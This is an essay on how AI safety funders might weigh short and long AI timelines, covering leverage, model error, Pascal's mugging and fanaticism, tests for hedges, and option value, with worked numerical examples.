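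The neglect argument works only if returns diminish, a point raised in the forum question *How much to optimize for the short timelines scenario*. If returns are S-shaped, the next person may achieve least where hardly anyone is working. One answer to Kokotajlo's 2020 question *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* was that very long timelines may be neglected as well as short ones, because they probably include a period in which AI disappoints and people stop thinking about its risks.

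Funders can also count neglect twice. A funder that has subtracted other people's spending, as the foundation did when others were spending $60 million, $30 million and $10 million, has already accounted for neglect and should leave it out of the multiplier. Suppose short timelines have three times the leverage for reasons other than neglect. The ideal division of the field's $200 million is then about $69 million, $85 million and $46 million, so the foundation should add $9 million to short timelines. This is more than the zero it would otherwise have added, but far less than $35 million.

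Work also has more leverage if AI arrives soon because that scenario is more predictable. We probably know which companies would build it, by what methods and under which political leaders, so people can prepare for a fairly definite situation, although knowing who will be in charge helps only if those people will listen. Levin points out in the Multiplier post that researchers planning for later dates have to speculate about how AI will develop by then. The effect is probably modest. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues put the ratio for relevance between 0.5 and 3, and one of the five thought that today's work would be more relevant to late AI.

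Delaney's "firefighting" argument starts from the distribution of risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely overall may still think it quite likely if AI arrives unusually soon. Suppose the foundation puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% on short timelines, 5% on medium ones and 2% on long ones (invented numbers again). The total risk is just under 8%, and short timelines account for 57% of it even though their probability is only 15%. But a dollar's leverage depends on how much of that risk it removes. If early AI is dangerous because nobody has time to do anything about it, the lack of time also reduces the dollar's leverage.

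Delaney's remaining reason, that it is easier to switch from short-timelines work to long-timelines work than the other way round, concerns when to act.

### Reasons to expect more leverage on long timelines

Resources have longer to grow if AI comes late. The effective altruism community supplies many of the people and much of the money for AI safety. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), estimate that the community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be 2 to 6 times as large after 8 years and 6 to 55 times as large after 18.

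But each contribution also adds less to a larger field. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work today leads to more work later, so that adding 1% to everything done so far keeps the total 1% higher indefinitely. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls, so the growth of the field cancels out. The comparison then depends only on the probability ratio of 0.22 and the ratio of past work on the two problems, which had a median estimate of 3. Their product is 0.66, which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions. Growth is therefore a good reason to favour long timelines for work that itself produces growth, such as recruiting and training researchers, but a poor reason for most other work.

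Many people in AI safety are also early in their careers, and Delaney expects them to be more senior and influential if AI arrives late. This applies to a graduate student but not to an official close to retirement, so it should affect what individuals do more than how a foundation divides its money. Some work takes years no matter who does it. Certain international agreements, for example, may be possible only after a series of earlier steps.

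A late arrival would leave more time to understand the problem. Taylor and MacAskill point out that researchers have analysed some important threats in depth only in the last few years. But one person who answered Kokotajlo's question observed that if AI is far away, what we know now is less relevant to it, and people will need years just to know as much about it as we already know about an early AI. This person thought the two effects roughly cancelled out, but wasn't sure.

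Delaney's political reason is that the Trump administration may be unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety regulation. If so, federal policy work has less leverage in scenarios where AI arrives before January 2029. The argument does not apply to work inside AI companies, because that work needs no new law.

### Playing to your outs

Delaney's list also includes "playing to your outs", which means working on the worlds where success is possible. Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes the phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind gains little from trying to limit the damage, and should instead work out which cards could still win the game and plan for drawing one, even if that is improbable. Similarly, somebody who thinks AI will almost certainly be disastrous if it comes soon might work on long timelines, because humanity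 survives mostly in futures where it had more time.

This and the firefighting argument both follow from the logistic success curve, an S-shaped model that Delaney mentions, though they seem to conflict. When success has probability *q*, a little more effort raises that probability by an amount proportional to *q* × (1 − *q*), which is greatest at 50% and close to zero near 0% or 100%. If an optimist puts the chance of success at 50% on short timelines and 95% on long ones, the same effort achieves about five times as much on short timelines. If a pessimist puts the chances at 2% and 30%, it achieves about eleven times as much on long ones. The two may still agree about when AI will arrive. These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that a year's work moves the world equally far along the curve on short and long timelines, which is doubtful when there is hardly any time left.

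Delaney finds it hard to say how these reasons balance, but thinks those for planning around short timelines are a bit stronger, and tentatively suggests planning for about the 30th percentile. This is the date by which the planner thinks AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. On Kokotajlo's March figures, that date was early 2029, and his median was 2030. For the invented foundation, it is about 2033 instead of 2039, if the probability of a medium timeline is spread evenly over its years.

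The suggestion implies that the foundation gives short timelines 3.7 times the leverage of the others, which puts half of its leverage-weighted probability before the 30th percentile. The multipliers in the table above put the halfway point nearer the 22nd percentile of Greenblatt's distribution. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that in theory one should weigh the effects of an action across all timelines.

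### The Forethought calculation

Taylor and MacAskill argue that most discussions of leverage leave out a factor, namely how good the future would be if AI did not take over. They set probability aside and compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development:

- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies very probably gets there first. AI then improves quickly, mainly through better software, which makes it likelier that one company or government gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that nobody else can resist. Governments have hardly adopted AI, and no binding international agreement exists. The AI safety community is rich but cannot spend most of its money usefully in time.
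- **End of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, though China might. New companies or a government project may have replaced today's leaders. Society has had a decade to get used to AI at the current level or above, and progress after automation is probably slower than in 2027.
- **End of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Researchers have had twenty more years to understand the problem, and progress after automation is probably slower still, so people may have time to put human-level AI to work on safety.

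Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover and *K* the value of the future if humanity avoids one. The expected value of the future is *P* × *K*, counting a future after takeover as worth zero. Work that makes takeover less likely has "takeover impact", equal to *K* times the rise in *P*. Work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing a coup carried out with AI, has "trajectory impact", equal to *P* times the rise in *K*. Someone trying to prevent a takeover should therefore care about *K* even if they can't change it, because preventing a takeover is worth more if a good future follows.

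To estimate *K*, each author guessed the probability of avoiding four kinds of failure. The first is extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. The second is other catastrophes, such as wars and engineered pandemics. The third is that the people in power lack good enough values, meaning values that would lead, through careful reflection, to the right ones. The fourth is that people fix their values too early, or that groups with different values fail to strike bargains. Each probability assumes humanity has avoided the failures in the rows above it.

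| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
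| Value of the future, *K* | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's percentages for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14, but correcting this doesn't change the ranking. MacAskill is much more pessimistic about every scenario, mainly because of the row on values, but leverage depends only on the ratios between dates. Both rank 2035 first.

Work aimed at 2027 has more takeover impact than work aimed at 2035 if its reduction in risk times *K* for 2027 exceeds the 2035 work's reduction times *K* for 2035. The break-even ratio between the two reductions is 0.27/0.21, or 1.29, on Taylor's figures and 0.068/0.044, or 1.54, on MacAskill's. So work aimed at 2027 must cut takeover risk by 29% to 54% more than work aimed at 2035 to do as much good. For example, if a team could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario, it would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5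 points in the 2027 scenario. On the published figures, work aimed at 2045 must cut the risk by 58% to 93% more than work aimed at 2035.

The required ratio also depends on how likely each date is. It doubles, to between 2.6 and 3.1, for someone who thinks 2027 is half as likely as 2035. If they think 2027 is twice as likely, the ratio falls to between 0.65 and 0.77, and work aimed at 2027 can be the better choice even if it removes less risk. A modest disagreement about dates therefore changes the required ratio more than the whole difference in *K* does.

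Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the rows on values and on reflection, which are the hardest to estimate. Each favours 2035 by 10% to 22%, while the row on extreme concentration of power favours it by only 5% on Taylor's numbers and 8% on MacAskill's. Taylor describes the numbers for values and reflection as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the row on reflection.

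### Different advice for workers and funders

Taylor and MacAskill conclude that efforts to prevent a takeover probably have the most leverage if AI is 2 to 10 years away, but they give different advice to people who do the work and people who fund it. They advise experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately to focus on the early end of that range. Their leverage there might well exceed the break-even level, because AI that arrives early is riskier and fewer other people will be working on that scenario.

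Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035. On short timelines, the scarce resource is likely to be skilled people, and a funder cannot train them in time even by spending tens of billions of dollars. With more years, a funder can expand organisations gradually. It may eventually be able to pay for human-level AI researchers, which can be copied without hiring or training.

For trajectory work, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on long timelines, such as 2045. Humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover with more time to prepare, so improvements to the future are more likely to matter. Taylor and MacAskill do not know whether such improvements are easier or harder to make on long timelines. People would have better ideas about what to do, but the AI safety community would probably have less influence over whoever was building AI. The advantage from a higher chance of avoiding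 takeover may also be small. If that chance were 70% on short timelines and 90% on long ones, the advantage would disappear if the work could achieve about a fifth less on long timelines.

The low value of the 2045 scenario depends heavily on China. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage at 10%, 30% and 50% in the three scenarios, and the chance of extreme concentration of power in that case at about half. But time alone does not shrink a lead, and the note argues only briefly that the West's lead will shrink: Chinese companies may overtake Western ones, China may learn to make advanced chips, and it may be better at expanding industrial production. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* partly supports the premise. It agrees that China would be in a strong position if AI took off only in the 2030s, but argues that robustly enforced sanctions could delay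 Chinese independence in chips until late in that decade. Anthropic, which wants the United States to keep its lead, also thinks the outcome depends on policy. In its view, America and its allies start from great strength and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

If China's chance stayed at 10% throughout and the United States took up the difference, then on Taylor's figures *K* would rise from 0.16 to 0.19 for 2045 and to 0.30 for 2035. Long timelines would still come last, because Taylor also expects worse values and worse reflection by 2045, partly because of China. If values and reflection also stayed at their 2035 levels, *K* for 2045 would be 0.30 too.

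Taylor and MacAskill put little weight on the ranking. They had expected longer timelines to have better futures, and they admit that a slightly different model, or estimates made on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. They think the conceptual point that *K* belongs in the calculation matters more than the numbers.

The note's short scenario is also closer now, about a year away instead of almost two when the note appeared on 22 January 2026. If the years are counted from today, the advice to plan for AI 2 to 10 years away no longer covers 2027. Grantees funded today would have to find staff and produce results within months to be of use in that scenario, so money has lost leverage there, while people already working inside AI companies have lost much less.

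Forecasters disagree about whether the scenario has become more probable. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and gave a date about five years later than the project's forecasters now expect. But METR published the paper in February, nine months before its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up.

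### Worlds in which one's own work matters

Arguments from leverage set aside futures in which one's work would achieve little. This is sound up to a point, because a scenario in which every available plan would turn out equally well cannot affect the choice between them. But Ladish warns against relying on "comfortable improbabilities", assumptions that people adopt because their plan would otherwise look hopeless. Ladish thinks it is reasonable to work on one thing that has to succeed if humanity is to survive, even when the other necessary things probably won't succeed. A person who can see no way to win should look for one rather than pretend that the nearest available scheme will work.

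Several such assumptions are much less likely to hold together than any one of them alone. For example, a researcher's technique might help only if AI arrives after 2040, if it still resembles today's systems, and if the leading government requires companies to use the technique. If each condition has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 2.7%. The technique would then need about 37 times the leverage of work that helps in every future to have the same expected value. Someone who accepts the conditions one at a time, months apart, may never calculate their combined probability.

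A plan also has effects in scenarios it wasn't designed for. Cotton-Barratt worried, as Ord does, that a false alarm could make it harder to win attention for the more likely case of a later arrival. A campaign built around 2027 should count that risk among its downsides.

Leverage is also harder to check than probability. By January 2028 everyone will know whether the forecasts for 2027 were right, but nobody will be able to see how much good a dollar would have done in the scenario that did not happen. The people best placed to estimate the leverage of a kind of work usually do that work themselves, and they have an interest in the answer. A funder can at least ask for the probability and the leverage separately, and get the leverage estimate from someone whose own programme does not depend on the answer.

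## How unlikely is too unlikely to fund

The probability in a funder's allocation formula usually comes from a forecasting model or an expert's argument, and either may be wrong. A funder may leave out a scenario that deserves money if it accepts a small estimate without question, or give a remote scenario most of the budget if it reasons that "it can't be ruled out, and everything is at stake."

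### When the model may be wrong

Suppose a second foundation, also with $100 million, expects AI sooner than the first (its numbers are invented too). Its forecasting model gives only a 2% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2045. The staff think there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong. In that case they would put late arrival at 30%, as the first foundation does. Their working probability is therefore

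0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

Of those 4.8 points, 3 come from the possibility that the model is wrong. If 2045 passed without transformative AI, the staff should therefore think it more likely that their model was wrong (3/4.8, or about 63%) than that a rare event had occurred.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this argument about scientific assessments of catastrophic risk. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability a reader needs is

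P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The overall probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues suspect that serious flaws are more common than that. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out the reactions of lithium-7. An American particle collider ran for five years while nobody noticed a gap in its safety argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the odds of a black-hole disaster at a later collider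 below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics must be far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

The correction matters most for very small probabilities. Ord and colleagues note that an estimate of 10% might change only to 10.001%, but that assumes serious errors are rare, which AI forecasters cannot assume. For example, the speed-up implied by METR's November report had looked very unlikely under the AI Futures Project's model. With the second foundation's allowance for error, an estimate of 10% rises to 12%, 30% stays the same, and 60% falls to 57%. Model error therefore justifies spending more on a scenario only if the model's estimate is lower than the one staff would fall back on if the model is wrong.

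The staff can also reduce the doubt. Ord and colleagues recommend independent calculations, and a "red team" that tries to show the risk is real while a "blue team" assesses it objectively. If a second model also gave 2%, and the chance that both were wrong was only 1%, the working probability would fall to about 2.3%. But the second model has to be able to fail independently of the first, so two models that extend the same trend line provide little more assurance than one.

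### Counting the same doubt twice

With logarithmic returns and equal stakes, the correction raises the second foundation's spending on late arrival from $2 million to $4.8 million. Model error justifies no further increase, but an organisation can easily add more without noticing. Suppose the forecaster makes the correction and reports 4.8%. A programme officer who also knows that models are unreliable repeats the calculation and gets 7.3%, and the board repeats it again and gets 9.6%. Further repetitions would bring the figure close to 30%, as if the foundation had no model at all. A board that accepts 4.8% but doubles the grant in case the model is wrong also counts model error twice.

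Some of the correction may already be in the forecast. Averaging the forecasts of several people who use different models allows for the possibility that any one of them is wrong, so the staff should add a correction only for errors that all of them might share. A forecaster can prevent much of this confusion by reporting both the model's output and the probability after allowing for error.

Leverage, steeply diminishing returns, and ambiguity aversion (a dislike of acting on poorly known probabilities) remain separate reasons to spend more. A board that is averse to ambiguity should say so instead of adjusting the probability again.

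### How a tiny probability takes over a budget

Once a funder accepts that small probabilities are often too low, it may seem reckless to ignore any scenario with enough at stake. The argument that leads from there to an absurd budget has three premises:

1. One option is better than another if it has the higher expected value, meaning the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up.
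2. There is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. A future with twice as many happy lives, for example, is twice as good.
3. Every probability above zero counts in full.

So for any certain benefit and any probability, however tiny, some prize is large enough to make the long shot better. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, calls this conclusion fanaticism. Diminishing returns do not prevent it. With logarithmic returns, a one-in-a-million scenario with a million times as much at stake as all the others gets half the budget. With a hundred million times as much, it gets 99%.

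*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem with a story in which an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a multiple of its contents. Pascal refuses because the more the mugger promises, the less he believes him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he will use them to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because he expects to gain 100 happy days on average and give up only one.

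The mugger wins by getting Pascal to state a probability before hearing the reward. If Pascal's probability had kept falling as fast as the promised reward grew, no offer would have been good enough. A funder should be wary of a grant applicant who does the same, first getting agreement that some story has at least a one-in-a-billion chance and only then describing how many future lives depend on it. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger relies on research into existential risk and humanity's long-term potential rather than magic. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes a blogger who argues in earnest that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently populous future would raise the expected number of future minds far above 10⁵².

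### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, rejects the third premise and holds that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. One of his reasons, as Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* explains, is that people live only once. Somebody who keeps taking long shots will very probably die before a rare win makes up for the losses. Wilkinson replies that this is less persuasive in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on many people's choices, and some of their long shots will pay off.

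Monton's other reason is that we seldom have enough evidence to tell whether a remote possibility has a chance of one in a billion or one in two billion, so a decision that depends on the difference has no basis. Rethink Priorities compares evidence to a microscope with limited resolution. A weather forecaster may be able to distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but perhaps not 11% from 12%. On this view, someone forecasting AI who can justify saying 15% rather than 5% still can't justify saying one in a million rather than one in a billion.

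Nobody has found a principled way to set the threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that is roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man will die within a day, and men of that age who feel well ignore that risk. Monton worked backwards from what he would pay for a certain gamble and arrived at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which makes Buffon's threshold about 200 billion times higher than his.

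Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how finely one describes it. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) examines this difficulty, and a forum summary of the paper gives the example of extinction by an asteroid on 4 January 2055, which is far less likely than extinction by a pandemic at some time this century. The same problem arises with AI dates. The first foundation gives a 15% chance to transformative AI before 2029, which is about 18,000 hours away. The chance that it arrives in any particular hour averages about 1 in 120,000, so a follower of Buffon could dismiss every hour and conclude that transformative AI will not arrive before 2029.

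A rule of ignoring chances below some threshold can also fail when many people each follow it. Rethink Priorities describes an asteroid on course for Earth and a billion people who could each launch a missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If they all ignore chances below one in 100 million, nobody launches, although together the missiles would have about a 63% chance of saving everyone. Cibinel (2023) argues that letting the threshold vary from case to case does not make the rule work, because any precise version either remains fanatical or leads to circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

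### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts the fanatical conclusion because he thinks rejecting it is worse. His first argument starts with saving one life for certain. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% seems better. So does lowering the probability by another millionth of itself in return for vastly more lives, and the same trade can be repeated. After about 14 million steps, the chance of saving anybody is one in a million, but if each option is better than the one before, this last option is better than saving one life for certain. To stop the chain, one must say that at some point no number of lives, however large, can make up for a tiny loss of probability. Wilkinson admits that some people will find this easier to accept than fanaticism.

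The argument Wilkinson considers strongest starts with a funder who prefers a certain small benefit to a long shot, however large the prize. The total value of the world also includes how well life went in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago, which the funder doesn't know and can't change. Wilkinson shows that if the funder includes this uncertainty in both options, and its probability distribution is of the right kind, the long shot becomes better by a very weak principle, because it is at least as likely as the safe option to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some. Yet the funder also knows that it would prefer the safe option again if it learned how well life went there, whatever the answer. Wilkinson thinks it irrational to hold a preference that one is certain to abandon on learning more.

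His arguments show that the alternatives also have unwelcome consequences, but they don't make it any more plausible that Pascal should give up his wallet. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas also conclude that every theory has to accept one of several unattractive results. A foundation can't wait for philosophers to settle the matter, but it can make most decisions about AI timelines without an answer.

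### AI dates and one-in-a-million events

Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, observes that people routinely and sensibly guard against risks of one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and a fatal crash caused by engine failure is rarer than one in a million flights. Pilots still practise for engine failure and plan for it before each take-off. Lewis therefore proposes a conservative threshold: nobody should invoke Pascal's mugging for probabilities of one in a million or higher. A lower probability makes a precaution proportionally less valuable but does not rule it out.

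A 10% or 20% chance that AI arrives within two years is at least 100,000 times above that line. Even the second foundation's uncorrected 2% is 200 times Buffon's threshold, the highest proposed. A funder can decide whether to hedge against such scenarios by weighing probabilities, returns and leverage as usual, without appealing to astronomical stakes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) likewise dismisses the Pascal's mugging objection to concern about AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

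The chance that one grant changes the outcome is much smaller than the chance of the scenario. According to the summary of Kosonen's paper, a conservative estimate is that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. If the effect is proportional to spending, a $10 million grant would reduce it by 1 in 10 million, which is below Lewis's line. This estimate assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in the next century. The summary gives 5% as the median expert estimate, and at that level of risk the same grant would reduce the risk by 1 in 200,000.

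Kosonen argues that in such cases people should consider what they can achieve together, as with the missiles. A commenter on the summary objects that donors control only their own money, so they have no reason to count everyone else's. But a grant can do good without preventing extinction. For example, an emergency plan may have a several percent chance of shortening a crisis by a week.

Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, noted that the reasons for dismissing efforts to protect the long-term future as unlikely to succeed tend to count against wearing seatbelts and voting as well. But he also thought it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

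Some stories about AI do belong in that class, and model error affects them differently. If a timelines model gave one chance in a million to transformative AI within two years, the staff should not believe it. With a 10% chance that the model is wrong, and a 30% chance of early arrival if so, the working probability is 3%. Now suppose an applicant wants money to prepare for a takeover next Tuesday by an AI that a hobbyist has built on a laptop. The foundation may well be wrong about AI, but hardly any of the ways it could be wrong would make this story likely. Allowing for model error can make a broad scenario, such as early arrival, likely enough to fund, but it usually adds too little to the probability of a detailed one.

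### A practical test for a hedge

A funder can screen proposals without settling the dispute over fanaticism by asking whether each one meets four conditions:

- The probability survives criticism from outsiders who gain nothing if the hedge goes ahead.
- Somebody can name a concrete action that would help if the scenario happened, and say who would take it.
- The funder can afford to lose the whole cost, as it probably will.
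- No equally plausible scenario exists in which the same action does comparable harm.

The last condition rules out most Pascal's muggings. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They replied that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, because there is no plausible mechanism either way, so the expected losses cancel. Rethink Priorities adds to the asteroid example a terrorist who has a one-in-five-billion chance of stealing a missile and using it to steer the asteroid towards Earth. Nobody can estimate such chances well enough to say whether the missile is a good idea.

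When the probabilities are a few percent, the staff can make the comparison. Suppose the first foundation considers paying lawyers to draft emergency powers that would let a president take over data centres. The staff estimate a 5% chance that the powers would prevent 20 units of harm from an out-of-control AI, and a 5% chance that a president would abuse them and cause 20 units of harm. The expected benefit is zero, so the grant fails the test. If requiring Congress to approve each use cut the chance of abuse to 1% and left the rest unchanged, the expected benefit would be 0.8 units, which the staff could compare with the expected benefit of spending the money elsewhere.

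### Twenty small hedges

Many proposals can pass the test at once. Suppose the second foundation receives twenty, each asking for 2% of the budget to prepare for a different scenario with a 2% probability. Each hedge costs only $2 million, but all twenty cost $40 million, or 40% of the budget. If returns grow with the square root of spending, the main plan achieves 23% less than it would with the full $100 million.

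This division is right if returns are logarithmic, the stakes are equal and the scenarios exclude one another, because the foundation thinks there is a 40% chance that one of the twenty will happen. With square-root returns, the twenty hedges together should get only about $2.2 million, or $110,000 each. Few teams can do anything useful with $110,000, so the foundation should probably fund the best one or two hedges and drop the others.

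The staff should also check whether the scenarios are different. If the twenty proposals are all preparations for the same 2% scenario, then with logarithmic returns they should share $2 million. If they describe twenty different ways AI might arrive before 2029, and the foundation gives early arrival a 15% chance, the twenty scenarios cannot each have a 2% chance unless they overlap, because without overlap their chances would total 40%.

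Correcting each scenario separately for model error makes the dilution far worse. If the staff raise every 2% to 4.8%, the twenty hedges take up 96% of the budget and leave 4% for the future that the foundation considers 60% likely. The mistake is to assume that each scenario would have a 30% chance if the model were wrong, which adds up to 600% across the twenty. Because the scenarios exclude one another, their chances in that case can average at most 5%, so the corrected probabilities can average at most 2.3%. The staff need to correct the whole distribution at once, so that it still adds up to 100%, and present all twenty proposals together, so that the board decides whether to spend $40 million on hedges instead of approving them one at a time without considering the total.

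## Option value: which work must start now and which can wait

A funder who thinks a scenario deserves money must also decide when to spend it. Some hedges are useless unless the work starts immediately, while others lose little by waiting and may gain from what the funder learns in the meantime. Option value is the extra value of keeping later choices open until more is known, which an ordinary comparison of expected values omits.

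### The cost of deciding too early

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry in a separate paper the same year. They considered a landowner deciding whether to build on a forest before anyone knows how valuable the forest will prove. The owner cannot restore the forest after building on it, but can still build next year if they keep it for now.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument with two periods. Let B₁(0) be the benefit of keeping the forest in the first period. Let B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) be the second-period benefits of keeping it and of developing it, where θ is whatever the owner learns in between. An owner who waits, learns θ and then chooses can expect

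B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}],

where E is the average over the possible values of θ. A conventional study settles both periods at the start, using averages, and so credits the forest with only

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The option value is the difference between the two. It can never be negative, because an owner who knows θ can always do what an uninformed owner would have done.

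Suppose, with invented numbers, that development yields 20 in the first period and 50 in the second. The forest yields nothing at first and then either 100 or 20, with equal probability. Developing now yields 70 and keeping the forest for good yields 60 on average, so the conventional study favours building. But an owner who waits can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 100 and build if it is worth only 20, which yields 75 on average. The option value is 15 and the net gain over building at once is 5, though economists have used "option value" for both numbers. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule, which is to invest now only if deferring loses more than the information gained by waiting is worth. Here deferring loses 10 and the information is worth 15.

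In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck apply the same reasoning to a firm that can build a factory now or wait until it knows whether prices will rise. Building now gives up the option to wait, so they count the value of that option as part of the factory's cost. Fisher shows that their formula is equivalent to the one for the forest.

Option value exists only when a decision is hard to reverse, its results are uncertain, and there is some prospect of learning more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, stresses that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved. A funder who waits for forecasters to agree on a date may be in that position, since Ord expects them to disagree until the events are upon us. The funder may still learn other useful things while waiting, such as which companies are ahead or which safety techniques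 work.

Option value does not always favour waiting, either. The OECD chapter observes that climate policy involves two things that cannot be undone, the spending on emissions cuts and the warming that happens during a delay. AI strategy has the same problem. A foundation cannot take back a grant, but it also cannot go back and write an emergency plan once AI has arrived. Acting early may therefore keep more choices open than waiting.

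A funder should also avoid adding a bonus for flexibility to a calculation that already includes it. The OECD chapter quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, who say anyone who has compared whole plans, including later choices, has no reason to calculate option value separately. The importance of option value varies by case. In a study of Costa Rican forests, it justified more conservation but mattered less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries.

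### One team and two projects

Suppose the foundation pays for one team that can do one project at a time (the numbers are again invented). Preparing for short timelines is worth 80 if AI arrives within two years, which has a 20% chance. Preparing for long timelines is worth 100 if it arrives later, which has an 80% chance. If the staff treat the projects as rivals, they compare expected values of 16 and 80 and choose to prepare for long timelines. But preparing for short timelines takes only two years, and the team can do the other project afterwards.

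| Plan | AI within two years (20%) | AI later (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long project first | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Short first, then long, with no loss from delay | 80 | 100 | 96 |
| Short first, then long, if delay costs the long project 30% | 80 | 70 | 72 |

The right order depends on how much the long project loses by starting late. If it loses a fraction *d*, the second plan yields 16 + 80 × (1 − *d*), which equals 80 when *d* is 20%. More generally, if *p* is the chance of early arrival, and *S* and *L* are the values of the short and long projects, the short project should come first when

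*d* < (*p* × *S*) / ((1 − *p*) × *L*).

The break-even loss falls to 9% if early arrival has a 10% chance and rises to 34% if it has a 30% chance. At a 50% chance, the middle of the range in the AI Futures Project's November forecasts for arrival before 2028, the short project should come first unless delaying the long one would destroy more than 80% of its value.

The extra 16 units come from doing the work in the right order, not from learning anything. The team will move to the long project in any case, because if AI has already arrived there is nothing left to prepare for. Learning matters when the long project can take more than one form. Suppose one version suits a world where American companies lead and another suits a world where Chinese companies lead. The two worlds are equally likely, and the wrong version is worth 40 instead of 100. A team that starts the long project now has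 to guess, and can expect 0.8 × 70 = 56. If the answer will be clear in two years, doing the short project first yields 96, and it remains the better plan as long as the delay reduces the long project's value by less than 50%. If the team would still be guessing in two years, the break-even loss is only 29%. The difference comes from option value in Fisher's sense, which here is the 24 units gained by knowing which version to build.

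A team that follows this reasoning can end up postponing the long project forever. After two quiet years, it may again see a 20% chance of AI arriving within two years, repeat the calculation and start another emergency plan. If the chance is 20% in every two-year period, there is a 33% chance that ten years pass without AI arriving, and the team would still not have started the long project. But the second emergency plan is usually worth less than the first, because much of the first will still be usable. The team should use this lower value in the formula, and it helps to decide in advance when to switch to the long project.

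### Is it easier to switch from short to long?

Delaney expects switching from short-timelines to long-timelines work to be easier than the reverse, because long timelines would leave time to work out a new strategy. Delaney makes an exception for plans such as community building, which take years of sequential work and "cannot be speedrun at the end".

The example supports the asymmetry, but the asymmetry doesn't settle which project should come first. A team that starts with the long project and learns too late that AI is near loses the whole short project, which was worth only 16 in expectation. Starting with the short project instead loses only a fraction of the long project's value, but that value was 80. Delaney's argument therefore holds only for work that loses less than a fifth of its value in two years.

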